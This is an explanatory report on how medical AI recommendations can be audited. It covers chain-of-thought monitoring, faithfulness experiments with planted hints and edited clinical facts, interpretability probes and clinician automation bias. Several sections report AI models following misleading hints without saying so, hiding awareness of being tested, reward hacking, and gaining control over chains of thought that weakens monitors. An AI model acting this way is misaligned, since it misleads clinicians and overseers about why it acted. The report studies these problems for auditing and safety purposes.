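In March 2025 the MHRA held a workshop on explaining medical AI as part of AI Airlock, its programme for working through regulatory problems with real products. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* reports the views of the regulators, clinicians, academics and companies who took part, and is not formal policy. Delegates argued that people who can see how a system reached a decision can find errors before they cause harm and work out who is responsible afterwards. In the hip case, people would suspect the vendor if its software chose the old result, and the hospital if its laboratory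 feed had failed. The woman's family would need a record too. Without one, they could dispute the choice of morphine but not the hospital's account of why the system recommended it.

These purposes call for different explanations. A regulator mostly wants to know how a system behaves across all its patients, while a doctor wants to know why it recommended a particular drug for a particular patient. Delegates also thought that too much detail could overload a clinician and reduce confidence, while too little could lead to blind trust. The workshop did not test these opinions.

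### The raw chain of thought

The chain of thought in the hip case is a good lead because it identifies the number that went wrong. There is also a technical reason to expect such leads. A standard language model passes text through a fixed number of layers before it produces each fragment, which limits how much reasoning it can do at once. To reason for longer, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, recommends monitoring this text alongside other safety methods, but says this misses some problems and may be fragile. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring the chain of thought can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs.

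That research is mainly about models that misbehave. A model that plans to break a rule may write something conspicuous, but a clinical error can look ordinary. Someone who reads only the chain of thought has no reason to doubt an incorrect "eGFR 62", so the auditor also needs the patient's file.

Omissions are harder to interpret. If the chain of thought had never mentioned the kidneys, the model might have received neither result, or it might have used one without saying so. Experiments on faithfulness show that models sometimes leave out information that changed their answers.

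The auditor also needs access to the full chain of thought. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that OpenAI temporarily asked the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, to process full chains of thought only with OpenAI's own models. The institute said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. A hospital with an ordinary contract is unlikely to get better access than a national testing body.

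### Summaries and later explanations

Some vendors withhold the raw chain of thought and show users a summary. Summaries are quicker to read but may omit the detail that matters, as in the hip case, where the summary leaves out the only clue. A hospital could ask for the raw chain after an incident if the vendor still has it, so it would be sensible for the contract to specify how long the vendor must keep it.

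An explanation that the model writes after its answer is weaker evidence still, because it cannot have influenced that answer. If someone asks the next morning why the system chose morphine, the model generates new text from the earlier conversation and the question. If the question mentions that the patient nearly stopped breathing, the model may well produce an apology and an explanation about her kidneys, whether or not they factored into its original answer. The explanation might still help a clinician judge whether morphine was a reasonable choice, as a textbook would, without showing why the system chose it.

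Manufacturers can also publish an explainability statement, which describes in plain language how a product generally reaches its decisions. Delegates at the MHRA workshop discussed one written by the company behind OncoFlow, a tool that suggests cancer treatments. They thought that existing statements often include too little about how users will interpret the information, and suggested that the MHRA endorse a standard template. An auditor could learn from such a statement that the system is supposed to use the latest kidney result, but not that it failed to do so for this patient.

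### Cited sources and patient data

A clinician can look up a cited guideline to check whether it exists and supports the recommendation. Auditing whether the recommendation depended on the guideline is much harder, because a system can find a suitable citation for an answer it would have given anyway.

The first two may be enough for the doctor at the bedside, and may also be enough for the US exemption for decision support. In the hip case, a screen that showed the date next to the kidney result would have given the doctor a chance to spot the error in a few seconds, without any account of the model's reasoning.

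A list of the information a system used doesn't show what it missed. Workshop participants agreed that a system must make gaps in its data sources clear, so that clinicians can judge whether the information is complete before they act. But the software can't detect some gaps. A patient's preferences and circumstances at home may never have entered the record, and participants worried that a model that reads only the record will miss them.

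### Testing what an answer depended on

If the hospital has kept the exact inputs and can still run the same version of the model, an investigator can answer the third question by experiment. They remove an item from the file, run the system again and see whether the recommendation changes. Suppose they do this many times with the old kidney result and the ambulance note, and keep that morning's result in the file throughout:

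| Items left in the file | Runs that recommend morphine |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20% |
| Old result only | 70% |
| Ambulance note only | 40% |
| Both | 80% |

The figure rises from 20% with neither the old result nor the note to 80% with both. Adding the old result raises it by 50 percentage points without the note and by 40 with it, an average of 45. Adding the note raises it by 20 points without the old result and by 10 with it, an average of 15. The two averages add up to the full 60-point rise, most of which comes from the old result.

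SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a common way to calculate feature weights, which express how much each input contributed to an output. It measures how much the output changes when an input is added, and averages that change over every order in which the inputs could be added. Twenty inputs have over a million combinations, so in practice the software has to estimate these averages.

One chart at the workshop used SHAP to show which words in clinical reports most affected the information an AI system extracted. BS/AAMI 34971:2023, a standard on managing the risks of machine learning in medical devices, encourages manufacturers to provide feature weights where possible. If a system is too opaque to explain fully, the standard calls for a justification and measures to reduce the risk.

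Workshop participants had doubts about SHAP and similar tools, because the tools rest on models that themselves need explaining and the factors they pick out may not match the way clinicians reason. Such a mismatch isn't always the tool's fault. If the tool gives an ambulance note a large weight in a drug choice, a clinician may find the result strange because the system was doing something strange. But these tools also test the system on files with pieces removed, which are unlike the files it normally handles, and its behaviour on them may not reflect what it did with the complete file.

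### Logged steps

Some systems divide the work into stages and save what passes between them. OncoFlow first extracts data from the patient's records, then matches the patient to treatments. It combines language models with fixed extraction rules and draws on national guidelines, clinical trials and lists of approved medicines. Clinicians see the steps from input to recommendation shown like a flowchart. Participants thought the steps would take time to review at first but less as teams got used to them. They wanted a short summary with the option to open the details.

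If ordinary software saves the output of each stage as it runs, the record accurately shows what passed from one stage to the next. A flowchart that a language model draws later is just another explanation written after the answer. In the hip case, a saved log would let an auditor trace the error to the extraction stage and then test that stage separately on other patients.

Developers can also put fixed rules between the stages. A rule that rejects kidney results more than a week old would have stopped this recommendation, and anyone could check later that the rule had run. A rule that only blocked morphine below an eGFR of 30 would have allowed it, because the eGFR passed to the rule was 62. A second language model could check the first instead, but one workshop participant asked how anyone would know which was right if the two disagreed, or what would happen if both were wrong.

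The best measurements of a staged system come from stroke care. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that summarises the case, follows four diagnostic steps based on guidelines, and then chooses one of four options: clot-dissolving drugs, mechanical removal of the clot, standard medical treatment, or no ischaemic stroke. The study compared this system with the same models working alone, using cases from two Chinese hospitals and published case reports.

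Across six models, the staged system reduced the average share of cases with a hallucination (something the model had made up) from 33.6% to 20.6%. Omissions fell from 38.5% to 24.5%. The most accurate version used DeepSeek-R1, which chose the right treatment in 83.0% of cases with the stages and 68.5% without them.

The comparison somewhat favours the staged system because the models working alone answered in free text, which an automated grader interpreted. According to the paper, this may have introduced errors. The fixed options improved treatment recommendations by about 4 percentage points on average, but made the models about 5 points worse at classifying the cause of the stroke. A format that makes a log easy to check can therefore make some answers less accurate.

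A hallucination rate of 20.6% still means an invented detail in about one case in five, and the log will include that detail along with everything else. In one failed case that Yan and colleagues describe, the system found the relevant details but added something false and reached the wrong conclusion. An auditor with the patient's file could find that error but could not tell from the log why the model made it. Even the DeepSeek-R1 version had a hallucination rate of 10.9%. The paper suggests that its error rates may be acceptable for decision support, which seems too lenient for a treatment that can cause fatal bleeding.

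The researchers also randomly assigned patients' cases to physicians working with or without the system's help. Of the twelve physicians' treatment decisions, 88.6% were correct with help and 73.1% without it. The physicians received the recommendation and the reasoning together, so the result does not show whether the reasoning helped. Nobody tested the system in live emergency care, and the study excluded cases with incomplete information, where a log would probably be most useful. The researchers recommend that future studies test complete logging of inputs, outputs and reasoning traces.

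### Readings of internal activity

None of the records described so far shows what happens inside the model. As a language model processes text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers mean.

A probe is one of the simplest tools. A researcher could run the model on many notes about patients with and without kidney failure, and find the pattern of activity that best separates the two groups. Measuring that pattern in the hip case would suggest whether the model had represented this patient's kidney failure. To learn whether that affected the recommendation, the researcher would have to strengthen or weaken the pattern and see if the answer changed. This second step is important because internal features with similar labels can affect a model's behaviour differently, according to preliminary findings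 in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026).

Probes work best when researchers know in advance what they are looking for. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes that detect when a model exploits how a task is scored instead of doing the task properly. A medical equivalent might detect when a model is guessing a missing laboratory value. That seems feasible, but researchers would first have to think of the fault and collect examples of it.

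Natural language autoencoders are more open-ended. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. A closer match between the rebuilt activation and the original means the description carried more information. Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

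For the hip case, such a tool might produce a sentence like "elderly patient with adequate kidney function", which would be very useful to an investigator. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly reward faithful or easily understood descriptions. The investigator could treat the sentence as a lead but would need to check it by other means, as Anthropic did with its own findings.

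No one can yet give a complete account of why a model chose a drug. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a plain-language guide, describes how earlier hopes for complete explanations faded in 2024 and 2025. Teams that mapped the same model got different maps, and a feature that seemed to represent God might also respond to text unrelated to religion. A supposed "kidney failure" feature could mislead an auditor in the same way.

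Leading interpretability teams have changed their goals. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, write that Google DeepMind's team has moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it can measure progress. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar shift at Anthropic towards work that could help with safety within 18 months. One reason is demand for investigations. After AI systems took part in cyberattacks on real targets, people wanted to know what the models had been "thinking", which Lindsey considers a natural question for interpretability. Hospital staff would want to know the same thing after an unexplained death.

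Nick Cammarata of Goodfire has since argued that most neurons in large language models have one main function, and that researchers had misread earlier evidence to the contrary. *I Can See Everything*, a post by the blogger thezvi, calls this an important advance but rejects the idea that interpretability will soon be solved. Even if every neuron had a clear label, an investigator would still need to work out which ones combined to make the model output a particular dose.

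Most of these methods come from work on general-purpose models, much of it about cheating or awareness of being tested. A hospital would need separate evidence that a probe works on clinical notes. It would also need access to the model's internals, which companies that sell their models over the internet do not normally provide. Anyone who runs an openly released model, such as MedGemma, can examine its internals themselves.

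### Reasoning that leaves no written trace

Models increasingly don't have to write down everything important, so better access to their internal activity matters more. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models perform without a chain of thought and how well they can control what a chain contains. It found that performance without a chain improves as a model gets better at predicting text during its initial training, and that some changes to a model's design also improve it. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its chain. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

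Perplexity is the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Its logarithm is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each fragment that actually came next. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that this average fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. The models were tested on predicting OpenAI's own computer code, so these numbers do not directly measure medical skill.

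Design changes can also weaken the scrap-paper argument. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a design that passes text through the same layers several times. Such a model can do more work before it has to write anything. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

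A model's chain of thought is probably a less reliable record of its reasoning on routine clinical questions than on difficult ones. Getting from "kidney failure" to "avoid the usual dose of morphine" takes only a step or two, which a capable model can probably manage without writing anything, so its chain of thought may be little more than commentary. Written steps are more likely to matter in a long problem, such as adjusting ten interacting medicines for a patient with several illnesses. But most prescribing decisions are short, and mistakes in them can still kill patients.

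*Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes that AI companies agree to limit development until they reach milestones in understanding and monitoring models, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, think developers can make the chain of thought itself a better record. Their method adds a training stage that rewards chains of thought for being informative about the model's final output. They tested it on three models whose chains of thought other training had made less useful to monitors, and monitoring improved in all three.

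This is encouraging because it suggests that the decline results partly from how developers train models. But a chain of thought can predict an answer well without giving the reasons for it. For example, "This patient should have morphine" predicts the recommendation perfectly but contains no information about her kidneys for an auditor to check.

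## Does the written reasoning show how the model reached its answer?

Researchers test whether the written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it describes how the model reached its answer. They change something, run the model again, and check whether the answer and the reasoning come out as they would if the reasoning were faithful.

Take the woman with the broken hip, whose system wrote "eGFR 62, no dose change needed" and recommended the usual dose of morphine. An investigator could edit the reasoning, replacing the 62 with that morning's 14, and let the model continue from there. They could edit the patient's file and see whether the dose and the reasoning both change. Or they could plant a hint, such as a note that the consultant prefers morphine, and see whether the model follows it without mentioning it. Each test can give a misleading result:

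| Test | What counts against the reasoning | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the reasoning | The answer stays the same | The model solved the problem again from the question |
| Edit the question | The answer stays the same, or the text ignores the change | Other facts already supported the answer, or the edited fact did not matter |
| Plant a hint | The model adopts the hinted answer and the text does not mention the hint | The explanation was too short to include everything |

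Editing the reasoning can also make it look more important than it is, because a model may follow whatever reasoning it is given. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026), a study of medical models that interpret images, raises this problem.

The tests also measure different things. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, list four conditions for a faithful chain of thought: the steps matter to the answer, the answer depends on them, the text includes every critical factor, and the reasoning is sound. A chain of thought can meet some conditions and fail others. For example, it may guide the model to its answer but omit the hint that prompted that line of reasoning.

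Two studies from 2023 established the methods for testing whether written reasoning shows how a model reached its answer. Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice examples so that the right answer was always in the same position. As Barez and colleagues recount, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the explanations never mentioned the pattern. Lanham and colleagues edited the reasoning, for example by replacing it with dots, and found that the answer often stayed the same.

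Medical researchers have not always taken these results into account. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. By its classification, 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI relied on a model's written reasoning as an account of what that model had computed.

### Removing the facts a model cites

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. Each model wrote up to five reasoning steps and supported each one with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked again. The answer changed about 10% of the time. They took this as a sign that most of the steps had not caused the answer.

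That conclusion goes too far, because the researchers redacted phrases in the question and left the reasoning alone. The experiment shows whether the model needed a particular phrase, not whether the written step contributed to the answer. One question describes a baby boy with repeated bacterial infections, silver hair and abnormal white blood cells, which together point to a rare immune disorder. Blacking out "recurrent bacterial infections" barely affects the case, because the next sentence says he has been in hospital several times with bacterial infections. A paediatrician would give the same diagnosis without the phrase, and could still sincerely cite the infections as a reason.

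The second argument in the paper is that removals helped more often than they harmed. It compares "damage", the share of removals that turned a right answer wrong, with "rescue", the share that turned a wrong answer right:

| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions right at first | 92 | 86 | 89 |
| Damage rate among these | 5% | 11% | 9% |
| Questions wrong at first | 8 | 14 | 11 |
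| Rescue rate among these | 31% | 14% | 22% |
| Average accuracy after a removal | 90% | 78% | 84% |

The rescue rates are higher, but they come from very few questions. GPT-5 lost about 4.6 of the 92 questions it had answered correctly (5%) and gained about 2.5 of the eight it had answered wrongly (31%). Removing cited facts therefore made all three models less accurate overall, as expected if the facts were useful. The models were also probably unsure about the questions they got wrong, so some of the rescues might have happened if the researchers had asked again without removing anything.

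### Planting a hint

The hint experiment in the same study gives stronger evidence. The researchers added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" to each question and asked the models for an answer and a short explanation. When the hint was wrong, GPT-5 followed it in 74% of cases, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 91% to 26%, and the other two did slightly worse.

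The search for acknowledgements of the hint found none in GPT-5's or Gemini's explanations. Claude's explanations mentioned the incorrect hint in 51% of cases, but Claude followed the hint equally often whether or not its explanation mentioned it. None of the three models mentioned the hint when it was correct.

These figures are not exact. The models had only two to four sentences to explain their answers, and the researchers counted acknowledgements by searching for set phrases containing the word "hint", which would miss wording such as "as you suggest". The choice of detector can change the results considerably. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three detectors to the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had influenced a model, and got faithfulness rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. For one model, the results differed by up to 31 percentage points. A better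 detector might find some missed acknowledgements by GPT-5 and Gemini, but it would have to find a great many to show that their explanations are reliable.

A hint can be legitimate evidence. In the earlier example of the suspected lung clot, a sensible physician would take the referral letter into account. The danger is that the model repeats the letter's conclusion but cites only the swollen calf and the flight. The hospital doctor may then think that two advisers reached the same diagnosis independently, when the model only repeated the one in the letter.

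Afolabi and colleagues also repeated a version of the experiment by Turpin and colleagues, in which the right answer in the examples was always B. The models wrongly chose B in only 1–2% of cases. Results from 2023 therefore don't all carry over to later models, though these exam questions may also have been too easy for the pattern to affect the models' answers.

An earlier benchmark, MedOmni-45°, used seven kinds of hint and scored models on accuracy, acknowledging hints and resisting misleading ones. According to Afolabi and colleagues, no model combined good performance with safety. Claude's results show that acknowledging hints and resisting misleading ones need separate scores.

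### Changing the clinical facts

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, with about 364,000 outputs from 14 models. They edited either the reasoning or a clinical fact in the question, such as the patient's age or sex, the severity of the illness, or whether a symptom was present.

For these clinical edits, the researchers checked whether the new reasoning mentioned the changed fact and whether the final answer changed. Their main measure is the Chain-Decoupling Rate, the share of edits after which neither happened:

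CDR = P(the text does not mention the new fact *and* the answer stays the same)

In their example, Llama-3.1-8B correctly chooses acetazolamide when asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. The researchers then change "acute" to "chronic", which is a different illness that develops in people who live at high altitude. Llama's new reasoning still refers to "acute mountain sickness" and it chooses acetazolamide again, which counts as decoupling.

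The researchers could calculate the rate only for the 11 open models, because they had not stored the reasoning of the three closed ones. Across 10,615 edited questions, the results were:

| | Answer unchanged | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Text mentions the new fact | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Text does not mention the new fact | **72.9%** | 16.6% |

Nine of the models had rates between 68% and 96%. The outliers were Meditron-7B, at 25.6%, and a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, at 50.9%. Their lower rates are not a good sign, because Meditron changed its answer without mentioning the new fact after 52.5% of edits, and the small model did so after 35.8%. Meditron also got only 24% of the original questions right, so it may have been guessing much of the time.

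The unchanged answers are weak evidence of a problem. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions, and for 98.5% of them, neither thought the correct answer had clearly changed. A model that took every edit into account would therefore usually have been right to keep its answer. The main evidence of a problem is the written reasoning, which mentioned the new fact only 10.5% of the time.

An explanation can also omit a changed detail and still be faithful. If someone changes a patient's age in a question about how a drug works, the explanation may leave age out because it played no part in the answer. Some of the edited questions also made little sense. One clinician rated 27% of them invalid, though the other rated only 6% that way. The method for detecting mentions is a smaller concern. The researchers mainly searched for particular words, but the rate was similar, at 74.3%, when they used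 another language model to classify the texts by meaning.

Even the mountain sickness example is ambiguous. If Llama did read the question as being about the acute illness, its text is an accurate record of that misreading. A clinician could spot the error by comparing the text with the question, which is what auditable reasoning is supposed to allow.

The cases where the answer changed, 19.5% of the total, are more worrying. The researchers ran the open models with settings that remove most of the randomness, so the edit almost certainly caused the change. Yet the text mentioned the new fact in only about 15% of these cases (2.9 of the 19.5 percentage points), and the proportion is the same without the two outliers. These cases support the paper's conclusion better than its headline figure does, because the new fact affected the answer and the reader usually could not learn that from the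 text.

The clinicians also reviewed 75 changed answers, and both judged 10 of them (13%) harmful. In one, a patient who appeared to have sepsis was reclassified from urgent to non-urgent after the patient's demographic details were edited.

### Does the text do any work?

Xu and colleagues call the reasoning "decorative", meaning that it does not drive the final answer. They add that decorative text may still be useful to a reader and does not necessarily misdescribe the model's process.

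Part of the researchers' evidence comes from editing the models' reasoning. The researchers deleted or reordered steps, changed numbers, inserted irrelevant sentences or cut the text short, then let the model finish. Accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points in 11 of the 14 models.

But average accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change, if as many become right as become wrong. The paper's appendix shows that cutting the reasoning short changed between 11% and 53% of answers in the seven models with results for that edit. In Qwen2.5-14B, it changed 17%, while a harmless paraphrase changed fewer than 1%, so the content of the reasoning affected some answers in at least that model. Some of the other edits were too minor to reveal much. One inserted a reminder about the order of operations, an arithmetic rule that would be easy to ignore in a medical question.

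The researchers also told nine of the models to answer without reasoning first. The median difference in accuracy was 0.4 percentage points in favour of answering directly. The models therefore mostly didn't need written reasoning for these questions, which is consistent with the point that they may make short clinical inferences without writing them down. This result provides little evidence about problems that a model can't solve without written reasoning.

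### Accuracy, consistency and agreement

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* tested six models and concluded that three signals are misleading guides to whether a model's reasoning can be trusted. These are whether the model is usually right, whether it gives the same answer every time, and whether it agrees with other models. A hospital might rely on such signals because testing every explanation by experiment would be slow.

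The paper's measure of faithfulness is the share of cited clinical concepts whose removal from the question changes the answer. It was 23.3% overall, 21.2% when the answer was correct and 39.8% when it was incorrect. It was also lower when a model answered more consistently over ten runs, with a correlation of −0.47.

Both patterns could arise without any difference in faithfulness. An easy case often contains several clues that point to the same diagnosis, so the model gets it right every time, even with one clue removed. In a hard case, the model may give either of two diagnoses, and almost any edit, or even just asking again, can change its answer. A model that gives one answer in 70% of runs and another in 30% will give different answers in 42% of pairs of runs, even when the case is unchanged. This random variation could make an unsure model look faithful.

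The paper's worked example, a newborn with a heart defect and a cleft palate, adds to the doubt. Three of the five concepts that the model cited count as causal, but two of those three, "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism", are conclusions that the model drew, not findings in the case as the paper describes it. It is hard to see what the researchers could have removed from the question to test them.

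The result on agreement between models has a similar weakness. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. This low overlap may not mean that the models reasoned differently, because repeated runs of a single model on the same question shared only 3–14% of their concepts. The measure may mostly reflect differences in wording, such as "cleft palate" in one run and "congenital dysmorphic features" in another.

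The study supports the claim that none of the three signals can establish faithfulness, but not the stronger claim that accurate or consistent models have worse reasoning. The hint experiments already show why the signals aren't enough. Three models that all follow the same line in a referral letter will agree with each other, and they will all be correct if the letter is right.

### Raw reasoning and the visible answer

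The tests of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini covered only the short explanations given with the answers. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) compared visible answers with raw chains of thought and found a large difference.

They added one misleading sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions. It was either a made-up clinical claim that supported a wrong answer or a bare assertion that the wrong answer was correct. They then checked a subset of 1,153 questions to see how often each model mentioned the sentence:

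| Model | Misleading sentence | Wrong answer adopted (all questions) | Visible answer mentions it (subset) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Made-up evidence | 63% | 90% |
| | Bare assertion | 73% | 27% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Made-up evidence | 43% | 46% |
| | Bare assertion | 62% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Made-up evidence | 21% | 48% |
| | Bare assertion | 49% | 13% |

The raw reasoning of the two open models mentioned the sentence in 81–98% of cases. OpenAI doesn't release GPT-5.4's raw reasoning, so nobody outside the company can say whether it would be equally informative.

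This is the best medical evidence for keeping raw reasoning. It also suggests that Afolabi and colleagues may have found no mention of the hint partly because they did not read GPT-5's hidden chain of thought, which might have discussed it at length.

A model can mention a sentence without saying that it decided the answer. The made-up evidence counted as mentioned if the model repeated the claim, even if only to reject it. Linzmayer and Elhadad therefore ran a more practical test. They used a cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, as a monitor, giving it either the raw reasoning or the visible answer and asking it to judge whether something other than the clinical evidence had steered the decision. They set the threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of normal decisions. The monitor caught 46% of the corrupted decisions from gpt-oss-120b's raw reasoning, and 78% once the researchers had described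 what corrupted reasoning looks like. It never caught more than 32% from visible answers.

The 78% is probably optimistic because the researchers developed their description from the same data they tested it on. Even if it held up, in a hospital where 10 in every 1,000 recommendations were corrupted, the monitor would catch about eight and wrongly flag about 50 others.

The effect of the misleading sentence also depended on its source. It raised GPT-5.4's rate of choosing the wrong answer by 71 percentage points when it was attributed to an authority, and by four when it was attributed to the patient. Ignoring a patient's guess about an exam answer is reasonable, but doing the same could be harmful if the patient is correcting an error in the notes.

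### Can reasoning be faithful if it leaves something out?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that leaving a hint unmentioned does not always prove that an explanation is unfaithful. Many influences shape a model's computation at once, and a few paragraphs of text have to leave some out. They argue that explanations that fail the hint test are often incomplete rather than false.

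The researchers first reproduced the pessimistic result, finding that three small open models failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it changed their answer. They then tested the same chains of thought in two other ways. They replaced the whole text with dots to see whether the answer changed, and they trained the model to forget individual steps. In some models, more than half of the chains that had failed the hint test passed another test.

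They also sampled many chains of thought for each question. If a model mentions the hint with probability *p* in each sample, the chance of at least one mention in *k* samples is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For one model, given a hint attributed to a Stanford professor, this chance reached almost 90% with 16 samples. For hints hidden in formatting or data tags, more samples made little difference.

This result is more useful to a researcher than to a doctor. A model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of attempts would still have an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, but a doctor usually reads just one. The rest of the argument is more persuasive, because an explanation that omits the referral letter may still accurately describe how the model used the swollen calf.

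Linzmayer and Elhadad found support for this in medical questions. They took 40 chains of thought that had led to the wrong answer without mentioning the misleading sentence, and cut each one off at various points. They then attached the first part to a copy of the question without the misleading sentence and let the model finish, so any pull towards the wrong answer had to come from the reasoning text. When the misleading sentence had given made-up evidence, the wrong answer typically became at least as likely as not about a third of the way through the text. When it had been a bare assertion, this happened nearly three quarters of the way through.

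So in these cases the written reasoning carried the influence of the misleading sentence through to the answer without mentioning it. The study had no comparison with ordinary reasoning, so part of the late rise after an assertion may just reflect how models normally settle on an answer towards the end.

For an audit, an incomplete explanation can be as serious a problem as a false one. If the model relied on an out-of-date laboratory result and the explanation omits it, an accurate account of the model's other reasons will not help anyone find the fault. An incomplete explanation can still be worth reading alongside the patient's file, while a fabricated one may mislead an investigator.

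### Training for faithfulness

Developers might be able to train models to write more faithful reasoning. *Position* (2026) suggests doing this with the same experiments that researchers use to test whether reasoning is faithful. If the reasoning states that the kidney result decided the dose, a developer could alter the result, see whether the dose changes as the reasoning implies, and reward the model if it does. This method would suit medicine well, because many clinical facts are easy to alter in a controlled way. But a model could learn to name only the factors that pass the test and leave out others that influenced its answer.

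Even so, this would be a stricter standard than Bakker and Anwar's, which rewards reasoning simply for helping to predict the output. Training can also accidentally make the reasoning less useful to a monitor. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that rewarding the wrong thing can have this effect, and reported some early success in reducing it.

Medical papers sometimes use "faithfulness" in another sense. *Clinical-R1* (2025) trained a small model to support its conclusions with details from the case and to explain why it rejected other diagnoses. The paper reports better "medical faithfulness", meaning that the reasoning fits the patient and medical knowledge. Doctors can check such reasoning more easily, and a model that invents fewer test results is clearly an improvement. But even well-referenced reasoning could justify an answer that the model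 reached in some other way, so a hospital buying a "faithful" model should ask how the developer measured faithfulness.

### Newer models

The newest model in these medical studies is GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, and most of the others are older or much smaller. General tests offer some guidance on newer models. A post on the forum LessWrong, *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on*, gave hints to more than 20 models, including Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The models were more likely to disclose that they had used a hint when the hint was wrong than when it was right. This comparison often relied on few examples with right hints, and for the newer models the author could read only a summary of the reasoning.

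Claude Opus 4.1 showed the same pattern in medicine, mentioning about half of the wrong hints and none of the right ones. One possible reason is that a wrong hint conflicts with the medical facts, giving the model a discrepancy to explain, while a right hint does not. If this holds in clinics, the reasoning will reveal the least when a model copies a correct diagnosis from the notes. Hospital staff will see good answers with good explanations, and may not discover the copying until the notes are wrong.

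### Beyond multiple-choice questions

Almost all of this medical evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, because a change from A to B is easy to detect. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, revised in October 2026, found only one clinical study, by Afolabi and colleagues, that removed reasoning steps to see whether they mattered. It found none that did this for free-text answers or for patient records built up over time.

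The percentages should not be applied to those settings. A real recommendation can change by degrees, such as from "give morphine" to "give a lower dose and watch her breathing", and researchers designing a test would have to decide how much of a change counts. Long records also contain repeated and contradictory information, so there are more possible influences for an explanation to omit. On the other hand, a complicated case may require the model to reason in writing. Linzmayer and Elhadad cite earlier research in which monitors did well when a task required written reasoning, and worse when the influence was subtle.

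An explanation can read well and still omit something that changed the answer. That finding does carry over, because it has appeared with several kinds of model and hint, and nothing about free text would obviously prevent it. How often it happens in clinical use is unknown.

The rubric review describes MamaBench, a set of 217 pairs of maternal and child health cases in which changing one detail changes the correct diagnosis. This avoids the main weakness in the study by Xu and colleagues, because a model that gives the same answer in both cases must be wrong in one of them. MamaBench scores only the diagnosis, but researchers could also check whether the written reasoning mentions the decisive detail.

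A hospital could run similar tests on its own system using invented patient files, without access to the model's internals. It might create pairs of files that differ only in the latest kidney result, and check that both the dose and the stated reason change. It could then add a misleading ambulance note to each file and see whether the note changes the recommendation without being mentioned in the explanation. Repeating each run several times would show how much the answers vary by chance. Several of the published results would have been easier to interpret with this check.

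## Do clinicians catch more errors when they can read the reasoning?

Reading a model's reasoning may help a clinician spot a false step and reject the advice, but it may also persuade them to accept advice they would otherwise have doubted. In the most direct test so far, radiologists who saw a model's step-by-step reasoning made more correct diagnoses than those who saw little more than its answer, but they were no better at rejecting its mistakes.

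In the hip fracture case, reading "eGFR 62, no dose change needed" would alert a doctor who remembered that morning's eGFR of 14, but it would give a doctor who had not seen that result another reason to prescribe morphine.

### Automation bias before language models

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. According to *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, autopilots did not eliminate crashes, partly because crews became complacent and imperfect guidance impaired their decisions. Much simpler software had a similar effect on doctors. In one study the article cites, clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, the mistake led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

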